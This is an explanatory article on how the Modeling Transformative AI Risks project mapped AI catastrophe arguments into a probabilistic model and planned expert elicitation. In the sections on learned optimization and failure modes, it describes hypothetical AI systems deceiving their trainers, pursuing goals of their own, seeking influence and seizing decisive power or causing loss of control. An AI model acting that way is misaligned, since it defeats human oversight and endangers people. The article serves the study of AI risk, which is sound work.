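# How the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project planned and gathered expert inputs

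## What the project was and what it set out to ask experts

In the Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project, about sixteen researchers tried to put the main arguments about AI catastrophe into a single diagram and then turn the diagram into a calculation. "Transformative AI" means AI that would change the world roughly as much as the industrial revolution did. People fear such systems for different reasons, and skeptics reject different steps of the argument. The team wanted to lay out all of those steps and then get experts to judge each one.

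The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project published a large, mainly qualitative map in a series of forum posts in 2021. The team planned to fill the map with expert judgments and tested an interview method on its own members, but judging by its publications, it never put the map's questions to outside experts. In 2023 the project published a much smaller quantitative model, using estimates that another organisation had already collected.

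### From a drawing to a funded project

The project grew out of a diagram in *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (Cottier and Shah, 2019). The diagram showed disputed claims about alignment (roughly, the problem of getting an AI system to do reliably what its overseer intends) as boxes connected by arrows. Many of the boxes held questions, such as whether the first artificial general intelligence will behave like a single agent pursuing goals, whether AI abilities will leap ahead suddenly, and whether current machine learning methods scale to human-level ability. Arrows marked "yes", "no" or "defer" led from these questions to the arguments and research approaches that each answer favours. For instance, someone who expects agent-like AI has more reason to demand something close to a proof of safety in advance. Someone who doesn't expect sudden leaps can hope to correct course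 along the way.

Cottier and Shah kept the scope narrow by choosing claims connected to AI systems working against humans and leaving out premises that the safety community mostly shared. One commenter pointed out that this scope excluded deliberate misuse of AI and non-technical questions, such as whether AI researchers will be careful by default. Cottier and Shah also warned that their arrows stood for evidence or loose relations, not logical implication.

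Another exchange in the comments on *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* is more relevant to what MTAIR later tried to do. A reader asked why an arrow ran from agent-like AI to humans losing out economically. One of the authors answered that he couldn't be certain of the original reason, because a few months had passed and he had not written it down in detail, but he offered a plausible one. He also turned down an arrow the reader suggested, because the connection was too weak for the diagram's "clutter budget". Such gaps are fine in a diagram meant to start conversations, but they are a problem for a calculation, where somebody has to state what each arrow means and how strong it is.

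MTAIR took on that job. It started at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) in Maryland, under the title "AI Forecasting: What Could Possibly Go Wrong?" APL funded the project for one year, and members from outside the laboratory volunteered. By 2021 the project had three leaders: Daniel Eth of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the policy researcher David Manheim, and Aryeh Englander, a mathematician at APL. Cottier also joined the team.

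APL declined to pay for a second year. Manheim then applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks to humanity's long-term future, and it granted $80,000.

### What the grant application promised

The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) grant report quotes the application, in which Manheim set two goals for the second year. The team would refine its model of the uncertainties behind AI risk and write it up as posts on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. It would also "continue developing and perform a series of elicitations" with AI safety experts, then publish the results with an interactive probabilistic model.

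MTAIR planned to ask experts about both the individual uncertainties and how those uncertainties combine to create risk. The second part would have required much more of experts than an ordinary survey, in which a respondent can simply give a 10% chance of catastrophe. MTAIR's experts would also have had to say whether the team's diagram had the right boxes, with arrows in the right places.

The project's resources look small by comparison. The application named seven people who would receive money, so an even split would have given each a little over $11,000. Most of the collaborators had other work or lacked funding to concentrate on AI safety. The timing was also awkward, because Manheim described the second year as 2020–2021 and the fund's payout date was 2 April 2021.

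Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who wrote up the grant, had doubts of his own. He thought the group promising, though he didn't know everyone in it, and he had trusted Manheim's judgment since an earlier grant in 2019. But the project struck him as "quite high-level and vague", and he was especially hesitant about unfocused proposals from teams this large. His best guess was that some promising researchers would get more time and money to think about AI risk in a fairly unconstrained way. The elicitations do not figure in that guess at all. Habryka was betting on the people, and he never assessed whether experts could or would answer the questions. (Eth, who was a guest manager at the fund that round, took no part in the vote or the final discussion.)

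### A map first, numbers second

The team divided the work into two phases. In the first, it would map the claims and cruxes and show how they connect. A crux is a disputed claim on which a larger disagreement depends. This phase was still under way when the introductory post appeared in August 2021. In the second phase, which was then mostly a plan, the team would convert the map into a quantitative model. It would use whatever data it could find, and experts would supply probabilities and their beliefs about the model's structure. Users could replace an expert's numbers with their own.

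A finished model could then have given a rough probability that transformative AI arrives by a certain date, that a particular catastrophe happens, or that a particular safety approach prevents it. More modestly, the team also wanted even readers who didn't believe the outputs to be able to change one input, such as the speed of hardware progress, and see how much that affected the case for a given research strategy.

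The project's summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), describes a first software version that "can incorporate probability estimates", but the report's abstract mentions no estimates from experts.

The project also sought expert input through the posts themselves. In *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, the page that collects all eight posts, David Manheim (2021) described reader feedback as a secondary goal and "a form of expert engagement / elicitation". Comments can reveal a missing or badly worded node, but they are a weak substitute for the plan in the grant application because commenters choose what to answer and rarely give numbers. The Alignment Forum page shows 26 comments across the eight posts, and none under the post about elicitation.

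### How to read the map

The map is an influence diagram, in which nodes stand for quantities or claims and arrows show which ones inform which. The team built it in Analytica, a commercial modelling program. An oval or rounded box with a thin outline is a single node. A bold outline marks a module, a group of nodes with its own diagram inside. Small squares stand for AND, OR and NOT. A name in italics marks a copy of a node that belongs elsewhere in the model, which saves the reader from following an arrow across several screens. The colours help to group nodes but have no formal meaning.

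At the top level, most of the boxes are modules. The inputs are on the left, including progress in hardware and neuroscience, and analogies with human evolution. The middle covers the routes to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI, the project's term for AI with very broad, roughly human-level abilities), how fast abilities might grow, and whether trained systems might come to pursue goals of their own. Safety research runs along the top. The two main outputs are at the bottom right. One covers an AI system, or a coalition, that gains decisive power over the rest of the world and causes an existential catastrophe, and the other covers a more gradual loss of control.

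An arrow from one node to another means that information about the first should affect one's estimate of the second. It does not have to mean that the first causes the second. How quickly human intelligence evolved has no causal effect on how quickly AI will improve, but some people treat it as evidence, and so the map has arrows from the analogies to the debates about AI progress. The arrows also never form a loop, so a computer can work through the diagram from inputs to outputs. (Analytica sometimes draws a two-headed arrow between modules, but this is a quirk of how it displays copied nodes.)

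A three-node example shows the arithmetic, using a debate the project mapped but invented numbers. The first node is the claim that advanced AI will be agent-like, and an expert gives it a probability of 0.6. The second is the claim that an AI system could feasibly redesign itself, which the expert puts at 0.5. Both have arrows to a third node, the claim that AI abilities will grow very fast. The expert has to give four probabilities for this node, one for each combination of the first two claims being true or false. If the first two claims are independent, the probability of the third is calculated as follows.

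| Agent-like? | Redesign feasible? | Chance of this case | Chance of very fast growth in this case | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Yes | No | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| No | Yes | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| No | No | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The products add up to 0.23, so this expert's answers imply a 23% chance of very fast growth. The calculation required six judgments for three yes-or-no nodes.

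Suppose a second expert gives agent-like AI a probability of only 0.2 and agrees with everything else. The result falls to 16%. A third expert accepts the original 0.6 but thinks very fast growth is 90% likely if both claims are true, which raises the result to 35%. Someone who asked all three experts only for the final number would hear 23%, 16% and 35%, and could not tell that the second expert disagrees with the first about what AI systems will be like, while the third disagrees about what would follow. Separating disagreements in this way was a large part of the project's purpose.

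Experts are also unsure of their own numbers. The team planned to handle this with Monte Carlo simulation, which computes a model's output many times with randomly drawn inputs to show the spread of results. In the example, the first expert might put the probability of agent-like AI between 0.4 and 0.8, and that of feasible redesign between 0.3 and 0.7. The computer draws a value from each range, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The results will all lie between 14.5% and 33.5% and average about 23%. One could do most of this on paper for three nodes, but not for a map of many modules, each with its own nodes.

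### What it means to elicit a judgment

Elicitation is a structured procedure for getting judgments, such as probabilities or definitions, from experts. For example, an engineer might give a range for the cost of a bridge, or a panel might rank a project's possible outcomes by importance. For a model like MTAIR's, the standard approach would be to draw the diagram, ask experts whether its structure is right, and correct it. Each expert would then give a probability distribution for each node. The modeller might average these distributions, and would then run a Monte Carlo simulation to produce the forecast.

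Gathering expert forecasts is usually easier when the questions are concrete and events will soon settle them. If an organiser asks ten people whether a named company will release a named product by March, all ten have the same event in mind. In April everyone can see who was right, and the organiser can give the better forecasters more weight next time. Many of MTAIR's questions had neither advantage, because experts dispute what some of the terms mean and nobody will know the answers for years, if ever.

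Experts' disagreements about AI risk are correspondingly large. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (2023), which introduced the project's later model, notes that two meteorologists would rarely put the chance of rain at 15% and 80%, but that gaps of this size are common when AI risk experts estimate the same probability. The reason for a gap isn't clear from the estimates alone. The two experts may have different evidence, have different ideas of how the relevant factors relate to each other, or be answering different questions.

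For this reason, the team first wanted to find out which terms experts understood in the same way. It needed to know this before it could separate basic disagreements, such as whether AI is safe by default or almost every possible AI would be misaligned, from differences in estimates, such as whether superintelligence has an even chance of arriving by 2030 or is very unlikely before 2050. It would ask for probabilities last, along with how confident each expert was in them. The team did not expect elicitation to produce correct answers to questions that rest on disputed assumptions.

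At least one of the leaders, Englander, knew how much work this would be. He wrote in a forum comment that "Properly done elicitations are hard" and that AI forecasting needed people with a professional background in elicitation. He described his own relevant experience as about a year of leading an AI forecasting project, presumably MTAIR in its APL year.

### Timeline, 2019 to 2023

- **15 August 2019:** Cottier and Shah post their map on LessWrong.
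- **About 2019–2020:** APL funds the project's first year. The exact dates are an inference from the grant application, which calls 2020–2021 the second year.
- **2 April 2021:** The Long-Term Future Fund pays out the grant round that includes the $80,000.
- **28 July 2021:** Manheim dates the page that will collect the project's posts.
- **16 August 2021:** The introduction to the large map appears, the first of the eight posts.
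- **19 June 2022:** The team submits its summary report.
- **25 August 2023:** The article on the smaller, working model appears on LessWrong, according to the list of posts by Englander there.

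## How the nodes were chosen and defined

Most of the nodes in the 2021 map came from published arguments. Team members reviewed the literature, picked out the disputed claims, and drew the arrows according to their own understanding of each debate. Researchers outside the project gave considerable feedback. Different members built and wrote up different modules, and Daniel Eth led the work of joining them.

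This way of working gave the map more nodes on questions that people had argued about at length. Ben Cottier's post *Modeling Risks From Learned Optimization* (2021), for example, covers the worry that training might produce an AI system with goals of its own. A group of nodes deals with whether such a system would deceive its trainers. Only two deal with whether its goals would match the intended ones outside training, because a mismatch seemed so likely that the team had noticed little debate about it. The module is also based mostly on one paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization*. The team considered replies to that paper but did not include them in the map, so an expert who rejected the paper's framing would have found few nodes on which to express that disagreement.

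Turning an argument into a node also took some interpretation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-time writer on AI risk, had tweeted about the language model GPT-3 writing a working app. The team took the tweet as evidence that machine learning systems gain ability easily as they get more computing power. A reader thought Yudkowsky meant instead that a simple program can learn many skills and that advanced AI need not be a collection of specialised parts. A team member replied, agreeing that this was Yudkowsky's immediate point but arguing that it led to the same conclusion about easy improvement.

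### The definition of HLMI

Nearly every module depends on HLMI. The team defined it as machines that, individually or collectively, can do almost all economically relevant information-processing tasks that humans do, or can learn them quickly by human standards. Because managers, scientists and company founders do such tasks, HLMI would need very broad abilities, including social ones.

The team avoided "artificial general intelligence" and "transformative AI" because many people think these terms carry disputed assumptions about intelligence or advanced AI. One of the map's disputed questions is whether general intelligence is a coherent concept, so defining the model's central event as the arrival of general intelligence would have assumed that it is. "Transformative AI" describes an effect on the world, and the team treated HLMI as a likely cause of that effect.

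"Almost all" in this definition could mean 90% of tasks or 99.9%. The definition also has no cost condition, so a system that did an accountant's work for ten times an accountant's salary would seem to qualify. Two experts who agreed about the technology could therefore give arrival dates for HLMI that are years apart, and the arrival date affects much of the rest of the map.

### From computing power to takeoff

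The hardware module estimates how much computing power a single HLMI project could buy each year by dividing its likely budget by the price of computing. The budget starts at the cost of the most expensive AI project as of 2021. It may keep rising at the recent steep rate for some years, then generally grows with the world economy. If a government launches a large project, the budget rises to about 1% of the richest country's GDP, as with the Apollo and Manhattan projects.

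Another module compares this computing power with the needs of seven routes to HLMI, including current deep learning, simulated evolution and human brain emulation. The model dates HLMI to the first route to succeed. The team noticed that this rule biases the date early, because the earliest of several uncertain estimates is often early by mistake. But each route succeeds only once its last requirement is met, which biases the date late. The team did not know which bias was larger, so it left both in place. It planned to combine the result with forecasts based on past trends and on other ambitious technologies.

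The module on analogies deals with how hard it is to make an AI system slightly more intelligent once it is near the human level. The evidence comes from human evolution, human culture, the brain, machine learning and the history of AI. The team separated judgments about what is true in these areas from judgments about what that implies for AI, because people often conflate the two. For example, a neuroscientist may be fairly sure whether the brain's cortex has a uniform design but much less sure what that implies about AI.

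The team combined the evidence with a naive Bayes classifier, which multiplies the starting odds by a factor for each piece of evidence. Suppose an expert starts with even odds that improvement is easy. If a uniform cortex is twice as likely when improvement is easy as when it isn't, the odds become 2 to 1. A second piece of evidence with a factor of 1.5 makes them 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. The method assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent once you know whether improvement is easy. A small human genome and a uniform cortex both suggest that the brain has a simple design, so entering them separately could count much the same evidence twice.

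These modules lead to the debate about takeoff, the transition from HLMI to AI far beyond human ability. In *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, Sammy Martin and Daniel Eth (2021) reduced this debate to four questions. One concerns an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up AI progress until the rate of progress is almost vertical over a large range. To show that the questions distinguish positions people actually hold, they filled in answers for Yudkowsky, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, the economist Robin Hanson and an unnamed sceptic.

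| Question | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Sudden jump around HLMI without self-improvement? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Economic growth after HLMI | Ever faster, with no significant doublings on the way | Ever faster, with full doublings of about a year on the way | Doubles in weeks to months | Doubles in years or longer |
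| Many systems of comparable power? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Martin and Eth based the answers on their understanding of what the three men had said in public. Hanson and the sceptic differ only on economic growth, so a survey limited to the yes-or-no questions would have shown them as agreeing.

The next topic is learned optimization, where the main worry is a mesa-optimizer, a learned algorithm that itself searches for ways to meet an objective. In Cottier's example, developers train an algorithm to find the way out of mazes in which every door, including the exit, is red. The algorithm learns to look for red doors, so in a new maze it searches just as skilfully but for the wrong thing. In the map, this kind of failure requires four things: HLMI contains a mesa-optimizer, its objective matches the intended one only in training, the mismatch is dangerous, and people fail to stop deployment.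 An expert who gave each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would get 41% for all four. At 50% a step, the result would be 6%.

The team considered its module on safety research much less finished than the others. It was often unclear which part of the alignment problem a research programme was meant to solve. The team also had no good way to represent partial success, such as when a programme missed its goal but produced ideas others could use.

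*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* presents the material in the same order, from analogies to failure outcomes. Its abstract lists the debates without redefining the terms.

### How precisely the nodes were worded

One node in the takeoff module is the number of fundamental breakthroughs still needed for HLMI. The team assumed that these are all roughly similar in size, so if few remain, the last could advance AI a long way in one step. But Martin and Eth had not settled on a definition of "fundamental breakthrough". They provisionally planned to count three major paradigms in AI so far and perhaps ten times as many smaller breakthroughs. "Few" would then mean at most two new paradigms and nine smaller breakthroughs. "Intermediate" would mean three to nine paradigms and 10 to 100 breakthroughs, and anything beyond that would be a "huge number".

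Martin and Eth also mentioned the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had named four breakthroughs that were still needed, including common sense understanding and the ability to build on earlier learning. Russell's answer is "few" if these are ordinary breakthroughs and "intermediate" if they are paradigms. Martin and Eth noted that his items seemed more fundamental than the ones on their own list. A forecast of one new paradigm and forty smaller breakthroughs fits none of the categories. Even after HLMI arrived, historians who agreed on everything that had happened could still disagree about the count.

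A second node is the claim that an AI system with "somewhat less" computing power than HLMI needs would be "much less capable" than HLMI. A team member's comment under *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* pointed out that whether this is true can depend on what "capable" means. Suppose that more computing power raises a language model's accuracy on some test from 99% to 99.9%. Its error rate has fallen tenfold, and if computing power also rose tenfold, this might be right on trend. But if the larger model can plan a year ahead and run a company, while the smaller one can only plan a day ahead and write news articles, then ability has jumped in terms of economic usefulness. The commenter preferred the economic meaning for this node, but admitted that all the available evidence came from tests like the one in the accuracy example.

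For some nodes, having the system in question would not be enough to settle the claim. GPT-3 already existed when Cottier wrote about mesa-optimizers, but Cottier was uncertain whether it met the definition. The claim that HLMI's training task will be "generic" is easier to check, because one could look at how the developers trained the system. Predicting the next word in a large and varied collection of text counts as generic, while training on worded maths problems does not. The wording is unclear about a system trained in both ways.

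The node for takeoff speed comes closer to something statisticians could measure, because it concerns the growth of the world economy once HLMI has matured. But the same commenter under *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* pointed out that it is hard to say which doubling time counts. The commenter suggested that it might be the fastest doubling ever reached, because growth might still be accelerating after the first fast doubling and physical limits must slow it down before the last. Nobody could identify the fastest doubling until growth had slowed.

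### From agency to catastrophe

The three nodes in the earlier example come from a chain of four questions that the team used to show how disagreements connect. The questions are whether HLMI will be agent-like, whether it could modify itself or design its successors, whether takeoff would then be very fast, and whether that would lead to catastrophe.

The map is least informative on the first question. *Modeling Failure Modes of High-Level Machine Intelligence* (Cottier, Eth and Martin, 2021) refers to a module on whether HLMI is a "utility-maximising agent", but it was unfinished and the team left it out of the series. That question is among the most disputed in the field, and experts could not have judged the module's structure without seeing its contents.

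The detailed map departs from the simple chain at the second and third questions. Martin and Eth describe two routes to an intelligence explosion, one through software and one through hardware. The software route requires that intelligence does not become steeply harder to improve, that no limit lies just above the human level, and that progress depends mainly on intelligence rather than on slow physical processes. None of these conditions involves agency. By definition, HLMI can do nearly all human tasks, including AI research, so people could use it to improve AI even if it had no goals of its own. Doubting that AI will be agent-like is therefore a reason to doubt fast takeoff in the simple chain, but not in the module.

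Fast takeoff makes catastrophe more likely mainly because people have less time to notice and correct misbehaviour, and because the leading project can pull further ahead of its rivals. That lead may give it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to overcome any opposition. Cottier, Eth and Martin could not say how large a lead this would take. One part of the map treats more than half of world GDP as certainly enough, but they noted that a project might start with less and gain power as it went, as Napoleon did when he built the Grande Armée during his conquest of Europe.

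The main catastrophe outcome requires a project that can gain this advantage, chooses to pursue it, and has interests that conflict badly with humanity's. Agency matters for the choice because an agent-like AI system may seek influence as a means to almost any goal. But the people in charge could also direct an obedient system to take power, and if their aims were bad enough, the result would be the same.

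The map also includes three kinds of catastrophe in which nobody gains a decisive advantage. In the first, many AI systems might pursue poor substitutes for what people want until civilisation cannot recover. In the second, AI systems might seek influence and take power together. In the third, people might use AI systems that work as intended to compete so fiercely that people destroy most of what they value. Only the second requires AI that seeks influence, so a low probability for agency does not remove the risk from the other two.

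The result depends heavily on the arrows, as the invented numbers from the earlier example show. The first two experts put the probability of agent-like AI at 0.6 and 0.2, and so reached a 23% and a 16% chance of very fast growth. Suppose both put the chance of catastrophe at 30% if growth is very fast and 5% if it isn't. The first expert's total is 0.23 × 0.30 + 0.77 × 0.05, or about 11%. The second expert's is 9%, so their sharp disagreement about agency hardly affects the result.

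If both accept another arrow, directly from agency to catastrophe, because agent-like AI would seek influence, they must replace their two probabilities of catastrophe with four.

| Very fast growth? | Agent-like? | Chance of catastrophe | Chance of this case, first expert | Chance of this case, second expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Yes | No | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
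| No | Yes | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| No | No | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.70 |

Multiplying the probability of each case by the chance of catastrophe in that case and adding the results gives a risk of 12.6% for the first expert and 6.2% for the second. Neither expert has changed their mind about how likely agent-like AI is, but their disagreement about it now makes the first expert's risk estimate about twice the second's.

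The map could represent many real disagreements as different numbers. For example, someone who expects deep learning to reach HLMI soon after matching the brain's computing power can give most weight to an estimate based on how much a human brain computes while growing up. A person who thinks deep learning will never reach HLMI can give more weight to an estimate based on all of evolution, and also assume that evolution was extraordinarily lucky.

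Other views require a different diagram. For example, a person might think that neither better software nor better hardware could sustain an intelligence explosion alone, but that each could keep speeding up the other. The team member who commented under *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* said that the map did not capture this possibility. The ban on loops also made it hard to represent feedback, such as the possibility that early AI might raise GDP, which would raise AI budgets, which would produce better AI. Cottier, Eth and Martin also thought the logic of their loss-of-control outcomes was "more binary" than was justified. They had left out recovery from a temporary loss of control, and worlds in which some HLMI systems are aligned and others are not. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, notes that the structure of catastrophe scenarios and the values of key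 parameters are still often contested.

### What readers said about the definitions

Comments on the Alignment Forum were concentrated on the early modules. The post on analogies had eleven and the one on routes to HLMI had eight, counting the team's replies. The posts on learned optimization and failure modes had none, so the definitions of the nodes closest to catastrophic outcomes received no public criticism there.

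The most serious objection concerned a node in the analogies module, the claim that machine learning "exhibits easy marginal intelligence improvements". A reader asked whether "machine learning" here meant today's algorithms, the algorithms that will eventually produce HLMI, or the whole field. The reader leaned towards thinking that a crucial insight was still missing. Someone with this view would answer "no" for today's methods, but might still expect a very fast takeoff once the insight arrived. In the map, that "no" would count as evidence that improvement is hard, and so against a fast takeoff. A team member mostly agreed, and said that later modules dealt with the different ways a jump could happen.

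Several comments were about categories. One reader pointed out that a program that built a huge diagram of probabilities from raw data would be both "symbolic" and "statistical" AI. Another proposed training a neural network to imitate recordings of human brain activity. The author who replied placed this under "other methods", then called that answer a cop-out and admitted that the model was not good at handling approaches that fall between its categories.

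A reader also questioned what the evolution nodes measured. The map treats the rarity of technological species as a sign of how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. But an animal might be as intelligent as a human and never develop technology, for instance because it lacks hands. If several such species had existed, evolving intelligence would take less computing power than the map implies. The reply was that intelligence and dexterity probably evolve together, and that it would take more than ten earlier intelligent species to cut the estimate by a factor of ten.

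One exchange was about whether a node belonged in the map. A team member doubted that the end of Moore's law, the long trend of ever denser computer chips, was a crux for anyone's forecast. They asked to hear from anyone who would expect general AI by 2035 if the trend continued, but expected it around 2050 because they thought the trend would stop. Another commenter replied that very few people would put their view that way, but that some hold beliefs about computing costs that imply something similar.

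## Why the team chose Analytica and what each node would have asked of experts

The team could have built its map as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable has a table of probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. A variable's parents are those with arrows leading into it. The earlier example about very fast growth was a Bayesian network with three variables. Researchers have written a great deal about filling such networks with expert judgments. In a forum discussion, somebody asked David Manheim how the approach compared with others.

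Some of his reasons for using Analytica instead were practical. The team had found few good options, he already knew the program, and the company that makes it was happy to support the project. His other reasons were objections to large Bayesian networks.

### The size of the tables

Manheim's first objection was that experts would have to supply too many numbers. He gave a formula for the size of one node's table:

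entries = levels of the node × levels of parent 1 × levels of parent 2 × …

A level is one of the values a node can take, such as "yes" or "no". A yes-or-no node with four yes-or-no parents has 2 × 2⁴ = 32 entries. The expert needs to state only 16, because the chances of "yes" and "no" must add up to 100% for each of the 16 combinations of the parents' levels. The number of entries rises quickly with more levels and parents.

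| Levels of the node | Parents | Table entries | Answers an expert must give |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 parents with 2 levels | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 parents with 2 levels | 32 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 parents with 3 levels | 729 | 486 |
| 10 | 2 parents with 10 levels | 1,000 | 900 |

Correcting the diagram takes a lot of work too. If an expert reviews the node with four parents and says that a fifth yes-or-no factor matters, the 16 questions become 32. The expert also has to reconsider the old answers, because none of them accounted for the new factor.

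The second objection was to the levels themselves. The arrival date of HLMI is a year, but a standard table needs a few ranges, such as before 2040, 2040 to 2060, and after 2060. An expert who moves an estimate from 2041 to 2059 then changes nothing, while one who moves it from 2039 to 2041 changes every result that depends on the date. Narrower ranges reduce this problem but make the tables larger. In the map's hardware module, available computing power is simply a budget divided by a price. With ten levels for each quantity, that division becomes a table with 1,000 entries. (A program could fill in the table, but the result would still be coarser than the equation.)

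Manheim also thought that a Bayesian network would commit the team too early to assumptions about independence. Leaving out an arrow in such a network means assuming that, once you know the values of a node's parents, you can learn nothing more about that node from anything else upstream. If one of these assumptions proved wrong, he expected to have to redo large parts of the network. This was a serious drawback for MTAIR because the project wanted experts to challenge the arrows.

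Manheim said that most software for Bayesian networks displayed clusters of nodes poorly, and that he knew of none that let a modeller leave parts undefined until later. The map had undefined parts, including the unfinished module on whether HLMI would be a utility-maximising agent. He also pointed out that a Bayesian network gives each node a single value, which doesn't suit a quantity like available computing power that changes from year to year.

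### Equations instead of tables

In Analytica, a modeller can define a node with an equation, so the hardware module can divide the budget by the price directly. A node can also hold a list of values, with one for each year or viewpoint. The team could have entered Yudkowsky's and Hanson's assumptions side by side, for instance, and compared the model's outputs.

The person who asked wasn't convinced that this was so different. They argued that if the team eventually added conditional probabilities, the map would be a Bayesian network anyway. Manheim replied that nodes in Analytica do not need to be conditionally independent.

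The questioner was right about the mathematics. A diagram without loops, in which every node has a probability distribution given its parents, is a Bayesian network whether the distributions come from tables or equations. Two nodes in an Analytica simulation also vary independently unless the modeller links them. But Manheim had a good practical point, because a missing link is easier to repair in an equation. The modeller may only have to add one term, whereas a table would double in size. The drawback is that somebody has to choose the form of the equation, and an expert may accept every number in it and still think the form is wrong.

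Analytica is much weaker at working backwards from evidence. In the three-node example, the first expert gave agent-like AI a probability of 60%, and the answers implied a 23% chance of very fast growth. Cases with agent-like AI account for 18 of those 23 percentage points, so if very fast growth then happened, the probability of agent-like AI should rise to 18/23, or 78%. Software for Bayesian networks makes this correction automatically and updates every connected node. Analytica calculates in the direction of the arrows, so the probability would stay at 60% unless the modeller wrote the reverse calculation by hand.

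The team wrote such a calculation in the analogies module, where the naive Bayes classifier works back from claims about brains and evolution to the ease of improving AI. Elsewhere the team mainly wanted forecasts, which run from inputs to outputs, so the loss was tolerable. The loss would have mattered more later, as events settled some of the nodes and the team could have used a Bayesian network to infer what they implied about the assumptions still in dispute.

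### The noisy-OR rule

Manheim acknowledged that there were clever ways around the problems with Bayesian networks, but he considered them complicated and outside the group's expertise. A standard way to reduce the number of questions is the noisy-OR rule, which applies when each of several causes could produce an effect by itself. The expert says how likely each cause is to produce the effect if it alone is present. The rule then assumes that the causes succeed or fail independently, so the effect is absent only if every cause that is present fails:

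P(effect) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The formula has one factor for each cause that is present. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* lists several reasons why HLMI might end up concentrated in a few projects. In an example using four of them and invented numbers, a sudden jump in ability has an 80% chance of producing concentration, secrecy about innovations 20%, high fixed costs 30%, and leading projects that absorb or eliminate their rivals 50%. If only the jump and the secrecy occur, the chance of concentration is 1 − 0.2 × 0.8, or 84%. If all four occur, it is 94%. The expert gives four probabilities instead of 16. Modellers often add a fifth, called the leak, for the chance that the effect occurs when none of the listed causes is present.

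The noisy-OR rule gives bad results when causes reinforce each other. In the three-node example, the first expert put the chance of very fast growth at 5% if neither claim is true, 10% or 20% if only one is, depending on which, and 50% if both are. A noisy-OR rule that matches the first three answers gives 24% instead of 50% when both claims are true, which lowers the overall chance of very fast growth from 23% to 15%.

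Noisy-OR would also hide a disagreement. The first and third experts in that example disagreed only about the case in which both claims are true. With Noisy-OR, experts are never asked about that case, so these two would get identical results. A similar rule exists for causes that are all necessary, but someone has to decide which rule fits each node before the questions go out.

### How two doctors filled a network

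Computer scientists at Utrecht University in the Netherlands did ask experts for the full tables. They worked with two cancer specialists on a network that would help doctors choose a treatment for each patient with oesophageal cancer. *Probabilities for a probabilistic network* (van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, 2002) describes the network as having over 70 variables and more than 4,000 probabilities. The team had so far elicited about 1,000 probabilities, for the 40-variable part that predicts how far the cancer has advanced.

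They had hoped to get many of the numbers from patient records and medical papers. But the disease is rare in the Netherlands, so there were too few records, and the papers often gave probabilities in the wrong direction. A paper might report what share of patients with the cancer smoke, while the network needed the chance that a smoker would develop it. They therefore had to get these numbers from the two specialists.

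According to *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, 2013), which dates from 1999, the team's first attempts to question the specialists failed, after over a year of trying standard methods on and off. The specialists found mathematical notation confusing. When they had to mark several probabilities on one line, they tended to space the marks in a visually pleasing way. They struggled to imagine 100 patients with the same rare combination of symptoms. The team also tried gambles, in which an expert chooses between two lotteries until both seem equally good, but these took too long and sometimes involved situations the specialists found unethical.

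In the method that finally worked, specialists read a few plain sentences about each case and judged how likely a particular outcome was. A scale next to the text had both numbers and words, from "(almost) impossible" to "(almost) certain". The numbers were needed, since the scale put "improbable" near 15% but the specialists used the word for 5% or less. They did so because oncologists avoid telling patients that anything is impossible.

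The specialists discussed each question and marked one agreed answer, completing 150 to 175 answers an hour. They finished in five interviews of about two hours each. For each interview, the interviewers spent about ten hours preparing and another two to five processing the answers, or 60 to 75 hours in total. Agreeing on the variables and arrows had already taken 11 interviews of two to four hours each.

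The specialists also found a shortcut that saved them from giving a full set of probabilities for every kind of tumour. After giving probabilities for the four depths to which one kind might have grown, they said that patients with another kind were "10% worse off". The team took this to mean that a tenth of the patients at each depth would move to the next one. If the first set of probabilities was 20%, 40%, 30% and 10%, from shallowest to deepest, the second would be 18%, 38%, 31% and 13%.

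The team could accept rough answers at this point because it planned to find out which numbers affected the results most and ask about those again. It could also check the network against real patients. In the first test, the stage to which the network gave the highest probability matched the recorded one for 94 of 155 patients, or 61%. The 2002 paper reported a match for 85%.

MTAIR's experts would have had a harder job than the cancer specialists. The descriptions reminded the specialists of particular patients, but nobody has seen a case of HLMI, and no records exist to test the answers against. The specialists also settled on one set of answers, whereas each MTAIR expert would have had to fill in a separate set because the project wanted to preserve disagreements. If the map had 100 yes-or-no nodes with four yes-or-no parents each, every expert would face 1,600 questions, which would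 take nine to eleven hours at the specialists' pace.

Better elicitation software would not have solved this. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (Mikkola, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reviewed methods for turning expert knowledge into the starting probabilities of statistical models. It concluded that practical tools for routine use were still lacking, partly because some methods handle only one quantity at a time. Statisticians can correct a poor starting estimate when data arrive, but MTAIR would have had to rely on many of its experts' estimates for years.

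### What the team planned to ask

Most work on catastrophic AI risk is qualitative, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* observes that it usually conveys uncertainty through narrative or a set of scenarios. The MTAIR team wanted explicit numbers. Experts would check the map's structure, then give a probability or a range for each uncertainty, along with their confidence in it.

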